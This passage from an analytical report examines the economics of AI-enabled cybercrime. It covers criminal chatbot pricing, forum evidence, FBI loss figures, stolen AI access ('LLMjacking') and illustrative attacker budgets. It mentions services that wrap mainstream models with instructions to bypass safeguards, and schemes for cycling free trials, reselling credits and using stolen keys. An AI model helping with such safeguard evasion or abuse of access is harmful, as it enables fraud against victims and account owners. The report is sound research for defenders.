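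The market has survived, and its cheapest services cost less than before. The table compares 2023 prices from Lin and colleagues with later prices from Red Hot Cyber, ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* and Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools for $8*.

| Service | Date | Advertised price | Underlying model | Price from |
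|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | 2023 | €109 a month | GPT-J 6B | Lin and colleagues |
| FraudGPT | 2023 | €90 a month | Unknown | Lin and colleagues |
| BadGPT | 2023 | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Lin and colleagues |
| Evil-GPT | 2023 | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Lin and colleagues |
| WormGPT 4 | From September 2025 | $50 a month, or $220 for lifetime access | Unknown | Red Hot Cyber |
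| A WormGPT copycat | 2026 | $15 or $50 a month | Unknown | ReliaQuest |
| Kriminal | August 2026 | Free to $99 a month | xAI's Grok | SecureWorld |
| MessiahGPT | August 2026 | 50 free queries, then from $8 a month | Unknown | Paubox |

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) explains that products now using the WormGPT name share no code with the original. Many pass the customer's requests to a model such as Grok or Mixtral, with instructions meant to get around its safeguards. Rivals can easily copy this, so competition should push the price down towards the cost of using the underlying model. Weak demand would also lower the price, and we can't tell from advertised prices which of the two was responsible.

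Some sellers still ask for much more. Access to Xanthorox through its website cost $300 a month, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, and the seller claimed to have built the models himself. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here—And Anyone Can Subscribe* called a video of the product an advertising stunt. ReliaQuest also found face-swapping software for $800 and custom AI systems for $1,500 to more than $8,000.

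Even so, most criminals don't seem to want a special chatbot. ReliaQuest concluded that they find it cheaper and more reliable to misuse mainstream models, sometimes through stolen accounts, or to run open-weight models with few restrictions. Forum listings also suggest this. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined 16,106 listings on three forums and found only 32 that involved models without safety restrictions.

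### Would successful criminals tell anyone?

This evidence comes only from people who talk openly, so it leaves out closed groups. Criminals with a profitable method also have good reason to keep it secret. Dupont and colleagues say that some posters are probably undercover security analysts. Sellers exaggerate what their products can do, and the security companies that write about them also have products to sell.

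Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, a secondary market in guides, improvements and technical support should have grown up around it, as one did around earlier hacking tools. They found hardly any sign of such a market up to the end of 2025.

This argument is good for tools that are hard to get or use. It is weaker for a mainstream coding assistant, because anyone can subscribe to one and it can explain how to use it, so someone can gain a lot from it without having anything to sell. In the study, when people asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use the AI companies' own products.

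A secondary market may also be forming. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes an increase since January 2026 in offers to hire or partner with AI specialists. ReliaQuest found someone who wanted help building an AI call centre and received many offers, and Hughes and colleagues also saw more demand for AI skills in 2026. By their own test, this is some evidence of real gains. But a job advertisement only shows that someone expects to profit, and people on these forums have expected to profit from many things that didn't work.

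Silence on the forums is hard to interpret. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that the methods had matured and people no longer needed to ask, but they take the silence about AI agents as a sign that few people used them. They have a reason to treat the two differently, because the article writers had first swapped advice and reported successes, and nothing similar happened with agents. Still, their argument is strongest against the claim that AI had transformed ordinary cybercrime by 2025, and it can't rule out large gains for a few skilled groups who never needed a forum's help.

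### Where the forums and the companies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict with the AI companies' disclosures exists because those disclosures cover different people. Hughes and colleagues left out groups like the Russian spies and ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases, while a random forum thread is usually unremarkable.

Some of the remaining difference is due to timing, since the conversations that Dupont and colleagues studied ended in July 2025, before most of the operations in that report began. Hughes and colleagues looked at 2026 and also found that criminals had taken up Claude. Both kinds of evidence show that in everyday misuse, fraudsters mostly want text and hackers mostly want to do familiar things faster.

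The sources disagree about the prediction that lower costs bring in new entrants. Anthropic concluded from the accounts it banned that AI helps unskilled people become dangerous, and Rapid7 agrees that AI lowers skill barriers. Hughes and colleagues, whose data run to July 2026, found that novices gained little. Both sides describe ordinary criminals over overlapping periods, so they can't both be right about the same people.

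Anthropic and the forum researchers may be seeing different parts of the same group, however. Anthropic sees attempts, so a beginner whose malware never worked can still appear in its figures. Forums attract complaints, and a beginner whose program works has less reason to post. Some beginners may have stopped visiting forums, since people who can ask a chatbot have less need of them. Hughes and colleagues describe falling traffic and an ageing membership. They argue that newcomers want company and a sense of belonging as well as knowledge, which is probably true of those who still visit.

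Individual cases don't settle it either. SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* describes a January 2026 attack on a Mexican water utility, in which Claude identified a possible route to industrial equipment. The security company ThreatDown presents this as AI helping an attacker work beyond their expertise. But the attacker had already broken into the utility's office network, so this looks like an experienced hacker trying something new, and investigators found no evidence that the hacker ever reached the equipment.

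AI could also push people into crime by taking their legal work, even if it doesn't make crime easier. Since mid-2025, forum users have increasingly worried about losing programming work to AI, and Hughes and colleagues warn that layoffs could push skilled developers into fraud. Becker's model predicts the same. An analyst who found a rise in first-time offenders would have to work out whether crime had become easier or legal work had become harder to find.

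Judging by the forums, a large wave of successful beginners before mid-2026 is unlikely, since at least some of them would surely have boasted about it. The forums are weaker evidence on whether there was a smaller number, or on what has happened since. A better test would compare people who first posted before January 2026 with those who first posted after it, counting how many in each group were selling a working tool or reporting a steady income a year after their first post. Hughes and colleagues have the archive for this, although the later group won't have had its full year until 2027.

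## Read incident databases and loss figures

If AI helps criminals earn more or reach more people, harm to victims should eventually increase, even if nobody mentions it on a forum. Incident databases, police statistics and industry surveys record harm from the victims' side. But they weren't designed to measure what AI adds to crime, so an analyst who uses them for that needs to know how each entry came to be included.

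### News coverage doesn't measure frequency

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of cases in which AI reportedly caused or contributed to harm. Human editors maintain it and require at least one report for each incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, ending with number 1618. Of these, 27 involved scams, impersonation or fraud. By comparison, victims filed about 27 complaints mentioning AI every 11 hours in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

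The mix of incidents depends on what the editors happen to research. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton came across AI-generated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns that such clusters don't show how often harms occur. The incidents also vary widely in size. In one, scammers used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. Another covers a whole platform, reportedly used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds.

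The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor that is almost entirely automated. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles into events, and language models then sort the events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (possible harm) and unrelated news. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October 2026, up from about 14,900 in mid-May.

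That is more than 20 new entries a day, but entries do not correspond one to one with harms. The monitor groups articles about an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become separate events. Three entries dated 3 October describe what seems to be one wave of attacks on South Korean banks and finance companies. An entry from the next day covers a speech in which SoftBank's chief executive warned about superintelligence. Yet the OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) treats a year of cryptocurrency scams as a single incident.

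These databases are good for finding cases, and one well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that criminals never use some technique. But a count may rise only because journalists have become more interested. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* points out that editors keep adding old cases, so counts for recent years can also look too low at first.

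### AI involvement is not AI causation

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counts complaints that victims file themselves. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. Complaints with the label "AI related" made up 22,364 of the total (2.2%) and $893 million of the losses (4.3%).

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" platform could be labelled even if the scammers used no AI. The label also misses cases where the victim never realised that a chatbot had written the messages, and the FBI acknowledges that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. So the true share of losses involving AI could be higher or lower than 4.3%.

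The average loss in AI-related complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud, whose victims lose a lot with or without AI, accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, so the gap doesn't show that AI doubles what scammers take. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 in complaints labeled AI-related and $117,000 in the rest. The average AI-related loss was smaller in romance fraud ($30,000 against $40,000) and technical-support fraud ($34,000 against $45,000). These comparisons are incomplete because the FBI's breakdown by crime type leaves out about 40% of the AI-related complaints.

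Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has better evidence of who used AI. It looked for known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, according to Investment Executive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that scam operations that had bought them took $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others.

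AI may have caused some of that difference, but big scam operations are also more likely to buy AI tools. And a scammer who pays for ChatGPT with a credit card is wrongly counted as a non-user of AI. Comparing the same operation's takings before and after its first AI purchase would be more informative, and blockchain records should make that possible. The OECD's entry attributes $14 billion in losses to scams using AI, but that was Chainalysis's figure for all cryptocurrency scams.

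IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) has a similar problem. The study covered 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. But AI-enabled attacks were concentrated in financial services and energy, and the average breach in financial services cost $6.3 million, so the type of victim could explain much of the gap.

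IBM also found that the AI-enabled share had risen by 56% in a year. Victims seldom see an attacker's tools, so some of the increase may be due to people suspecting AI more readily. The study can't show whether AI made breaches more common, because every organisation in it had suffered one. IBM also sells security products, which is another reason to check what its headline figure compares.

### What a break in a trend looks like

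An analyst can avoid the labelling problem by looking at totals. If AI removed a constraint that was limiting attacks, their volume, losses or success rate should depart from the earlier trend. If AI only made some other step easier, the totals should hardly change. The analyst picks a data series and a date, projects the earlier trend forward from that date, compares the projection with what happened, and then looks for anything else that changed at the same time.

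The closure of the domain service Freenom shows that the test works for a cost unrelated to AI. Freenom offered free domains under five country codes, including .tk. According to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape 2023*, 14% of phishing attacks in past years had used Freenom domains. Freenom stopped registering new ones in January 2023. The number of new phishing domains under country codes fell from 72,000 that month to fewer than 20,000 in February and about 12,000 in April, according to gHacks' *Number of new country code phishing domains dropped significantly thanks to Meta*.

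The total number of phishing attacks also fell between February and April, while millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. That fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's suspicion that the bottleneck in phishing is domains rather than writing, but slow adoption of ChatGPT by attackers would produce the same pattern.

The shortage didn't last. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Trends May July 2023* reports that attacks rose 21% from the previous three months even though the number of phishing domains fell 15%, as phishers went from 1.8 attacks per domain to 2.6. They also found other suppliers. A researcher told Krebs on Security (2023) that phishers flock to whichever company is running a promotion on domains, buy hundreds or thousands, then move on. Domain Name Wire's *New phishing report names and shames TLDs, registrars* (2024) reports that newer domain endings supplied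 42% of phishing domains in the year to April 2024, up from 25% the year before.

*Why Phishers Love New TLDs Like .shop, .top and .xyz* (Krebs on Security, 2024) reports that phishing rose nearly 40% in the year to August 2024, with much of the growth in very cheap domain endings such as .shop and .top. This concentration suggests that domain prices contributed to the rise, which someone who saw only the 40% figure might attribute to AI. But phishers using AI would want cheap domains too, so the pattern doesn't rule AI out.

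The episode also shows how much the choice of data series matters. Annual totals could easily have hidden a shortage that lasted a few months. This research found phishing increasing, but phishing complaints to the FBI fell by 35% between 2023 and 2024. Most people who get a phishing email don't report it, so complaints are a poor guide to how many emails criminals send.

### FBI losses before and after ChatGPT

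Losses reported to the FBI were $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022. From 2023 to 2025, the first three full years after ChatGPT's release, they were $12.5 billion, $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. Losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years.

The 2025 losses are above or below trend depending on how the analyst projects earlier growth. If losses had kept growing at the average percentage rate of 2020–2022, they would have reached about $40 billion in 2025, nearly twice the actual figure. Adding the average dollar increase from those years each year instead gives about $19.5 billion, slightly less than the actual figure. The analyst should choose a method before seeing the result, though two years of growth during a pandemic are a poor baseline for either.

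The test can only detect large effects. Suppose AI added 5% to losses in 2025, or about $1 billion. Without AI, losses would have grown by 20% that year instead of 26%, and neither figure would look unusual.

Breaking the losses down by crime is more informative. The fraud row in the table adds up the crime types that the FBI counted as fraud in 2025. The intrusion row covers what the FBI calls cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and SIM swaps (thefts of phone numbers).

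| Crime | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | Change in complaints, 2024–2025 | AI-related share of 2025 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fraud | $10.65 billion | $13.86 billion | $17.70 billion | +27% | 4.2% |
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +52% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion | +16% | 1.0% |
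| Technical-support fraud | $0.92 billion | $1.46 billion | $2.13 billion | +33% | 0.9% |
| Romance fraud | $0.65 billion | $0.67 billion | $0.93 billion | +29% | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.41 billion | $0.80 billion | +87% | 0.9% |
| Intrusion | $0.67 billion | $0.41 billion | $0.52 billion | +21% | 1.2% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send them money. Fluent emails and cloned voices should be especially useful here, yet losses in 2025 were only 3% higher than in 2023. This is some of the best evidence that writing was not the bottleneck for these criminals, unless companies got better at checking payments over the same period.

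Investment fraud grew much faster, but cryptocurrency prices could explain some of the growth. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses in 2025, more than half the total. When prices rise, victims' holdings are worth more dollars and scammers' promises of huge returns sound more believable, so fraud losses can increase even without AI.

The number of fraud complaints comes closest to showing a break. Excluding extortion, which had already jumped by 79% in 2024, complaints rose by 4% in 2024 and by 35% in 2025. The average loss fell by about 5% in 2025. The profit calculation predicts this pattern if AI makes it worth pursuing people who have less money, but the pattern would look the same if more people had started to report small losses. Complaints about harassment also rose by 85% in 2025, and threats of violence more than tripled. Cheaper scam messages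 can hardly explain that, so a change in how people report crimes, or in how the FBI sorts them, probably explains part of the increase.

Under-reporting distorts a trend only if the share of victims who report changes. If 10% of victims report one year and 12% the next, reported losses rise by 20% with no increase in crime. Chainalysis's figures have a different problem, because the company raises its estimates for past years as it finds more criminal addresses. It first put scam losses for 2024 at $9.9 billion and later raised this to $12 billion, while its first estimate for 2025 was $14 billion, according to Investment Executive. Growth from 2024 to 2025 is therefore 41% using the first estimate for 2024, but only 17% using the revised one. The total for all illicit cryptocurrency in 2023 rose even more, from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year, according to Chainalysis' *The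 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025).

The FBI's figures on intrusion are too incomplete to test much. Losses were lower in 2025 than in 2023. Adding breaches of personal data, which the FBI lists separately, gives $1.41 billion in 2023, $1.87 billion in 2024 and $1.83 billion in 2025, again with no surge in 2025. But victims of espionage usually have no loss to report, and the ransomware figures usually leave out lost business and recovery costs. Some ransomware victims report no amount at all. Reported ransomware losses for 2025 totaled just $32 million. Surnow's *Who Pays?* lists single ransoms of $15 million, paid by the casino company Caesars in 2023, and $19 million, paid by a law firm in 2026. One company's decision to file a complaint could change the annual total by half.

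Attackers' speed may be a better early sign. Surnow reports that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use as a weapon fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. An analyst would need the figures for each year in between to see how much of that fall came after AI models could write exploits.

### Murray's missing crime wave

In May 2025 Malcolm Murray, the lead author of SaferAI's models of cyber risk, asked, "Where is all the AI-enabled cybercrime?" Cybersecurity experts he had surveyed the year before had forecast large increases by then. Models had improved rapidly at coding and writing, but the FBI's loss figures showed only the same steady rise as before. Murray rated the plausibility of six possible explanations. The table compares his ratings with later evidence from AI companies, criminal forums and the FBI.

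| Explanation | Murray's rating | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards keep criminals away from useful models | Low | AI companies keep catching criminals who use their models |
| Criminals are slow to adopt AI | Low | Forum users took up coding assistants on a large scale only from January 2026 |
| Criminals are waiting for the perfect moment | Very low | Criminals have used AI in live attacks without waiting |
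| AI does worse on messy real tasks than in tests | Medium-high | True of beginners with broken code, less so of skilled groups with AI agents |
| Existing methods are already cheap and profitable | High | Fits the flat losses from business email compromise |
| AI helps with only some steps of an attack | High | Less true of hacking by 2026, but cashing out seems little changed |

Slow adoption deserves a higher rating than Murray gave it. Murray argued that people now take up new technology very quickly, since ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, but reorganising a criminal business takes much longer than opening an account. Murray makes this point under another heading, comparing criminals to factory owners who needed decades to redesign their work around electricity. The FBI's newest figures end in December 2025, just before coding assistants became common on the forums, so the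 report for 2026 will be the first to cover a year in which ordinary cybercriminals used them widely.

Murray's economic explanation also holds up fairly well, though the loss figures can't confirm it without data on attackers' costs. If a scammer who used to write messages by hand now uses a model to write them, a scam that would have happened anyway becomes an AI-enabled one. AI-enabled crime could therefore be very common without any rise in total crime. Verizon's finding that attackers mostly use AI for techniques they already had is consistent with this.

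### No visible change is not the same as no effect

Murray's six explanations omit the possibility that victims' defences improved at the same time. Suppose AI lets scammers send 50% more messages, while better filters and bank checks cut the share that succeed by a third. The number of victims stays the same, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. An analyst looking only at losses would conclude that AI had no effect, although without it the number of victims would have fallen by a third.

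The FBI data cover some defences. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal in the cases it handled. Another programme warned 3,780 people that they were caught in a cryptocurrency investment scam, and saved them an estimated $226 million. These sums together equal about 4% of reported losses, which is too little for these two efforts alone to be masking a large AI effect.

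Banks and email providers stop far more fraud than the FBI does, so their records would provide a better test. If the number of blocked messages and refused transfers tripled while losses stayed on trend, attackers would have become more productive, but defenders would have blocked the additional attempts. Defenders would also have paid to do so. Becker counts spending on enforcement as part of what crime costs society, and victims' losses don't include it.

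## Estimate what attackers spend

Victims' losses give a rough upper bound on attackers' revenue. Estimating profit also requires knowing the attackers' costs, which victims almost never see. Evidence of those costs is scattered among forum prices, wages mentioned in leaked chats, and AI bills that went to someone other than the attacker.

Six items cover most budgets: access to AI models, other tools and infrastructure, labour, a way to reach or break into victims, cashing out, and losses from bans or arrest. Each figure needs a date and a source. Bills and payments are better evidence of spending than advertised prices, which are only what sellers hope to get. Where no figure exists, the analyst has to assume one and say so.

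### Wages, entry and cashing out

The best evidence of what criminals pay each other comes from their own leaked messages. The internal chats of Conti, a ransomware gang, leaked in 2022, and those of Black Basta leaked in 2025. Conti had managers, recruiters and salaried programmers. Much of its spending was therefore fixed, since it owed wages even in months when no victim paid.

Leaked chats are more reliable than forum posts about what attackers spend, because people discussing payroll with colleagues aren't trying to impress customers. But the chats come from large gangs and mostly date from before coding agents were common. A crew of three friends who split the takings may pay no wages.

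Murray and colleagues assumed that a Russian cybersecurity worker earns $2,500 a month. At that salary, wages for their ten-person ransomware gang would come to $25,000 a month, only a quarter of the gang's assumed costs. Either criminals earn far more than legal employees, or three-quarters of the budget goes on other things. An analyst needs to know which is true, because AI can replace labour but won't reduce a money launderer's fee.

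AI can also add to attackers' wage costs, since some criminals now recruit the AI specialists that Sophos described. Others offer specialists a partnership, usually for a share of the proceeds, so the crew pays less if the attack fails.

Criminals can pay for access to victims by buying a working login outright or by giving the thief a share of the proceeds. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group called TeamPCP that stole companies' cloud credentials and made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. A scam crew doesn't need logins, but it has to pay for advertisements or lists of phone numbers.

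Infrastructure is often cheap compared with labor. According to Anthropic, the ShinyHunters affiliate who searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials used ten rented Amazon servers. Assuming each server cost $200 a month, all ten cost $2,000 a month, less than one professional's wages.

After a ban, an attacker has to buy a new account and loses working time while he gets it. Suppose an account costs $60 and a worker paid $2,500 a month loses one day per ban, worth about $115. Four bans a month would then cost $700, nearly two-thirds of it in lost time. The cost of arrest is harder to estimate. A 1% annual chance of losing $500,000 in savings and future income would cost $5,000 a year on average, but both numbers are guesses, and few criminals are likely to know their chance of arrest.

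### The list price of AI access

The official price of AI is easy to look up. ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month per user, according to *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. When software calls a model directly, the provider usually charges by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, based on American companies' spending, put the average price per million tokens at $1.15 in March 2026 and $0.68 in September, a fall of 41%.

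Some of that fall may have come from customers choosing cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reported that the most advanced models' share of usage dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. An attacker who needs the best model may therefore not have saved 41%.

Many attackers avoid paying the official price. Google Threat Intelligence Group found some abusing free trials and opening a new account whenever the old one reached a limit or was banned. One group linked to China tried to use a program that opens and cancels premium accounts automatically. Another group, which targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, pooled accounts from several AI companies so users could share the cost.

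Groups like these can presumably afford $200 a month. Account cycling also hides their identities and makes each ban less disruptive, so it isn't good evidence that they are short of money.

Free accounts still take work to get. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes an AI video company that offered free trials and received more than 105,000 fraudulent sign-up attempts in one month. The attempts came from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address. Kirk, who works for the identity-security company Okta, counted attempts, not successes, so the number of trials the fraudsters obtained could be much smaller.

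Others resell promotional credit. A service called Poison Claude, which had nearly 900 active users, collected $100 credits from Amazon's cloud business and used them to sell cheap access to Anthropic's models. Another reseller claimed to use credits meant for startups, which can reach $100,000 from Anthropic and $350,000 from Google. A $350,000 credit is worth as much as 3,500 of the $100 credits, so a fraudster can justify far more effort to get one.

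Discounts on the underground market vary widely. Kirk found access at 70% to 90% below standard subscription prices. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* mentions a campaign that resold stolen access at 40% to 60% off. IT之家 reports discounts of up to 97%. The table applies these discounts to a $200 subscription.

| How the attacker gets access | Price to the attacker per month | Who bears the rest of the cost |
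|---|---|---|
| Official subscription | $200 | Nobody |
| Stolen access at 40–60% off (Techzine) | $80–120 | The account's owner |
| Gray-market access at 70–90% off (Kirk) | $20–60 | The account's owner, or the company that gave the credit |
| Largest reported discount, 97% (IT之家) | $6 | Usually the account's owner |
| Free trial | No fee, but some labour | The AI company |
| Key the attacker stole himself | No fee, but he gives up its resale value | The key's owner |

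Cheap access may also be fake. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers who sold discounted access to Claude. They secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, and sold those to other resellers. If half the sellers at $60 a month did this, a buyer would pay $120 on average for each month of real access, and some buyers would lose their own accounts. Buyers of criminal chatbots run similar risks.

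### Stolen access and the people who pay for it

Security companies call the theft of AI access "LLMjacking", after the large language models (LLMs) that the thieves use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves.

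Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* estimated in 2024 that a victim could lose over $100,000 a day if thieves used the most advanced models. By 2026, Mandiant was seeing bills that large.

The victim's bill is a poor estimate of the thief's income. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a Mandiant case in which a reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, while one victim company paid almost $1 million for what they used. The reseller would need about 16,700 monthly payments to collect $1 million. With 900 customers, as many as Poison Claude had, it would collect $54,000 a month.

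It is also a poor guide to what an attacker would have spent on AI if he had been paying. People use more of a service when it is unlimited and someone else gets the bill. In another case in the same study, thieves sent a model more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. The requests must have come from automated agents, many customers, or both, and probably few of these users would have bought as much at the official price.

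Attackers who steal keys also use them for their own attacks. Anthropic points out that a stolen key provides something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking political hacker, ran a month-long campaign in spring 2026 entirely on stolen keys, so doubling the official price of Claude would not have raised his costs. He targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14.

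GTG-50020, the criminal who switched from attacking hotel-booking companies to attacking the AI industry, shows how valuable AI access has become. After breaking into an AI vendor's test environment, he first took the vendor's keys for several AI providers and then used them to run his own attacks. He went on to attack about 30 AI companies. His stated goal was access to an unreleased version of Claude. He tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, and all failed.

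Resale alone probably doesn't explain this change of target. At $60 a month, he would need 25,000 monthly payments to earn $1.5 million, the least he had sought for one earlier victim's data. Free computing power for other attacks would add to the return, and an unreleased model might have been worth a lot to him because he couldn't buy it. He may also have wanted it out of curiosity or for status. Without knowing his earnings before and after the switch, we can't tell whether attacking AI companies was more profitable.

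Stolen access still has an opportunity cost. A thief who uses a key himself can't also sell all of its capacity, so he gives up the resale price. Hijacked computing power also has other uses. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who used other people's AI models both to steal credentials and to mine cryptocurrency. According to Muncaster, Google expects criminals to favour stealing AI access over hijacking computers for mining, and already sees some groups specialising in theft and others in resale.

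A thief's budget is usually best estimated as the resale value of the stolen access he uses, which lies between zero and the official price. An AI company can't price thieves out of the market, because charging more makes keys more valuable and more attractive to steal. Honest customers also pay the higher price, including security teams who use the same models for defence. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, sees this as an economic advantage for attackers, who get their tokens much more cheaply than defenders do.

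### What rising underground prices can show

Underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled on average in 2026, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, as summarised in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). The figure covers accounts for Gemini, Claude and programming tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Google says demand for them has risen sharply.

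Rising official prices are an unlikely cause, since the average price of a token fell between March and September. But a price can rise because demand grew or supply shrank, and Mitchell doesn't give the sales figures needed to tell which. Suppose criminals sold 10,000 accounts a month at $30 and the price then rose to $60. If sales grew to 15,000, demand must have increased, but if they fell to 5,000, supply must have shrunk, perhaps because AI companies were closing stolen accounts faster.

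More demand wouldn't necessarily mean more attackers, either. A student in Shanghai who uses a model for homework pushes up the price as much as a scammer who uses it equally often. Sysdig found in 2024 that some thieves sold to people whom AI companies had banned and to buyers in countries under sanctions. Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China use fraudulent accounts to reach American models that they can't get legally. Some customers may not realise they are breaking the rules, because the resellers' websites look professional.

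The average price can also rise because the goods change. If sellers offer more accounts for expensive programming agents and fewer for basic chatbots, the average goes up even if no individual product costs more. A Claude account in September also gave access to better models than one in January, so buyers may have been paying more for a better product.

The effect of bans should be easier to detect in the price of guaranteed access. IT之家 reports that some sellers replace banned accounts for free. These sellers have to include the cost of bans in their prices. If an account without a guarantee costs $20 and a guaranteed month costs $60, the seller probably expects to supply about three accounts. If AI companies halve the time an account survives, the seller needs about six. In a competitive market, the guaranteed price should then roughly double, while the price of a newly stolen account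 without a guarantee should stay the same or fall.

An analyst could therefore track the ratio between the two prices for the same product. A rising ratio would suggest that accounts stop working sooner, which is what an AI company hopes its safeguards will achieve. If both prices doubled and the ratio stayed at three, growing demand or a shortage of stolen accounts would better explain the increase. This is only a rough test, because sellers may add a margin for convenience or break their promises.

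Even a real doubling in price may not matter much to attackers. A $200 subscription sold at a 90% discount would go from $20 to $40, and a crew that pays one worker $2,500 a month is unlikely to change its plans over $20.

### What laboratory costs leave out

Laboratory studies offer the most precise figures in this field because researchers can measure their own model fees exactly. Carlini and colleagues paid $90 for each serious flaw they found in browser extensions, and Czybik and colleagues paid about three cents for each personalised phishing email. But these costs cover only one step of an attack. If 10% of recipients click on the phishing email, and we assume that one click in 20 leads to a loss, the fees come to $6 per victim.

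A study that reports only the cost of successful attempts can badly understate what attackers spend. If each attempt costs $5 and one in 20 works, an attacker spends $100 on average for each success. The $90 figure avoids this mistake because it divides the fees for all 200 extensions by the three serious flaws.

The $90 cost per serious flaw doesn't include the work of checking the model's 54 reports. If we assume that each check takes half an hour and labor costs $15 an hour, checking would add $405 to the $270 in model fees and raise the cost per serious flaw to $225. The attacker also has to choose programs worth searching, build working attacks, and turn the access into money.

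Laboratories pay the official price, but an attacker who got the same access at 90% off would pay $27 in fees instead of $270. Including the labour of checking, each serious flaw would then cost $144. The total cost would fall by only 36%, because labour is the larger expense. Cuts in official prices have the same limited effect if people still do part of the work.

Smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, allow a more complete test. Researchers can run an attack on a copy of the blockchain and count the money it would have taken. In one such simulation, published by Anthropic in 2025, AI agents searched recently created contracts for unknown flaws. The attacks one agent found were worth only slightly more than its model fees.

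With a margin that thin, factors left out of the laboratory test determine whether the attack is profitable. An attacker with stolen access would keep most of the takings as profit, but a modest laundering fee or a rival who emptied the contract first would turn the profit into a loss. Most other crimes have even more steps between the laboratory result and the money, so a low cost per successful test is by itself weak evidence of profit.

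### Two example budgets

The two crews below are invented to show how the parts of the estimate combine. The first is a scam crew of five people who chat with victims. Each uses a gray-market AI account at $60 a month, the top of the range that Kirk's discounts imply. The second is a data-extortion crew of four, which steals companies' files and demands money not to publish them. Its AI agents use $25,000 worth of tokens a month at official prices, and the crew buys them at 90% off. One of Kirk's victims received a bill for $25,000, but it is an assumption that a real crew would use that much.

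| Monthly item | Scam crew | Data-extortion crew | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI access | $300 | $2,500 | Reported discounts, assumed usage |
| Other tools and infrastructure | $1,700 | $5,000 | Assumed |
| Labour | $4,000 | $10,000 | Assumed; the second uses Murray and colleagues' salary |
| Reaching or entering victims | $2,000 | $20,000 | Assumed |
| Cashing out | $6,000 (30% of takings) | $30,000 (20% of takings) | Assumed |
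| Expected losses from bans and arrest | $1,000 | $12,500 | Assumed |
| **All costs** | **$15,000** | **$80,000** | Calculated |
| Takings | $20,000 | $150,000 | Assumed |
| **Profit** | **$5,000** | **$70,000** | Calculated |
| Profit if AI access costs ten times more | $2,300 | $47,500 | Calculated |

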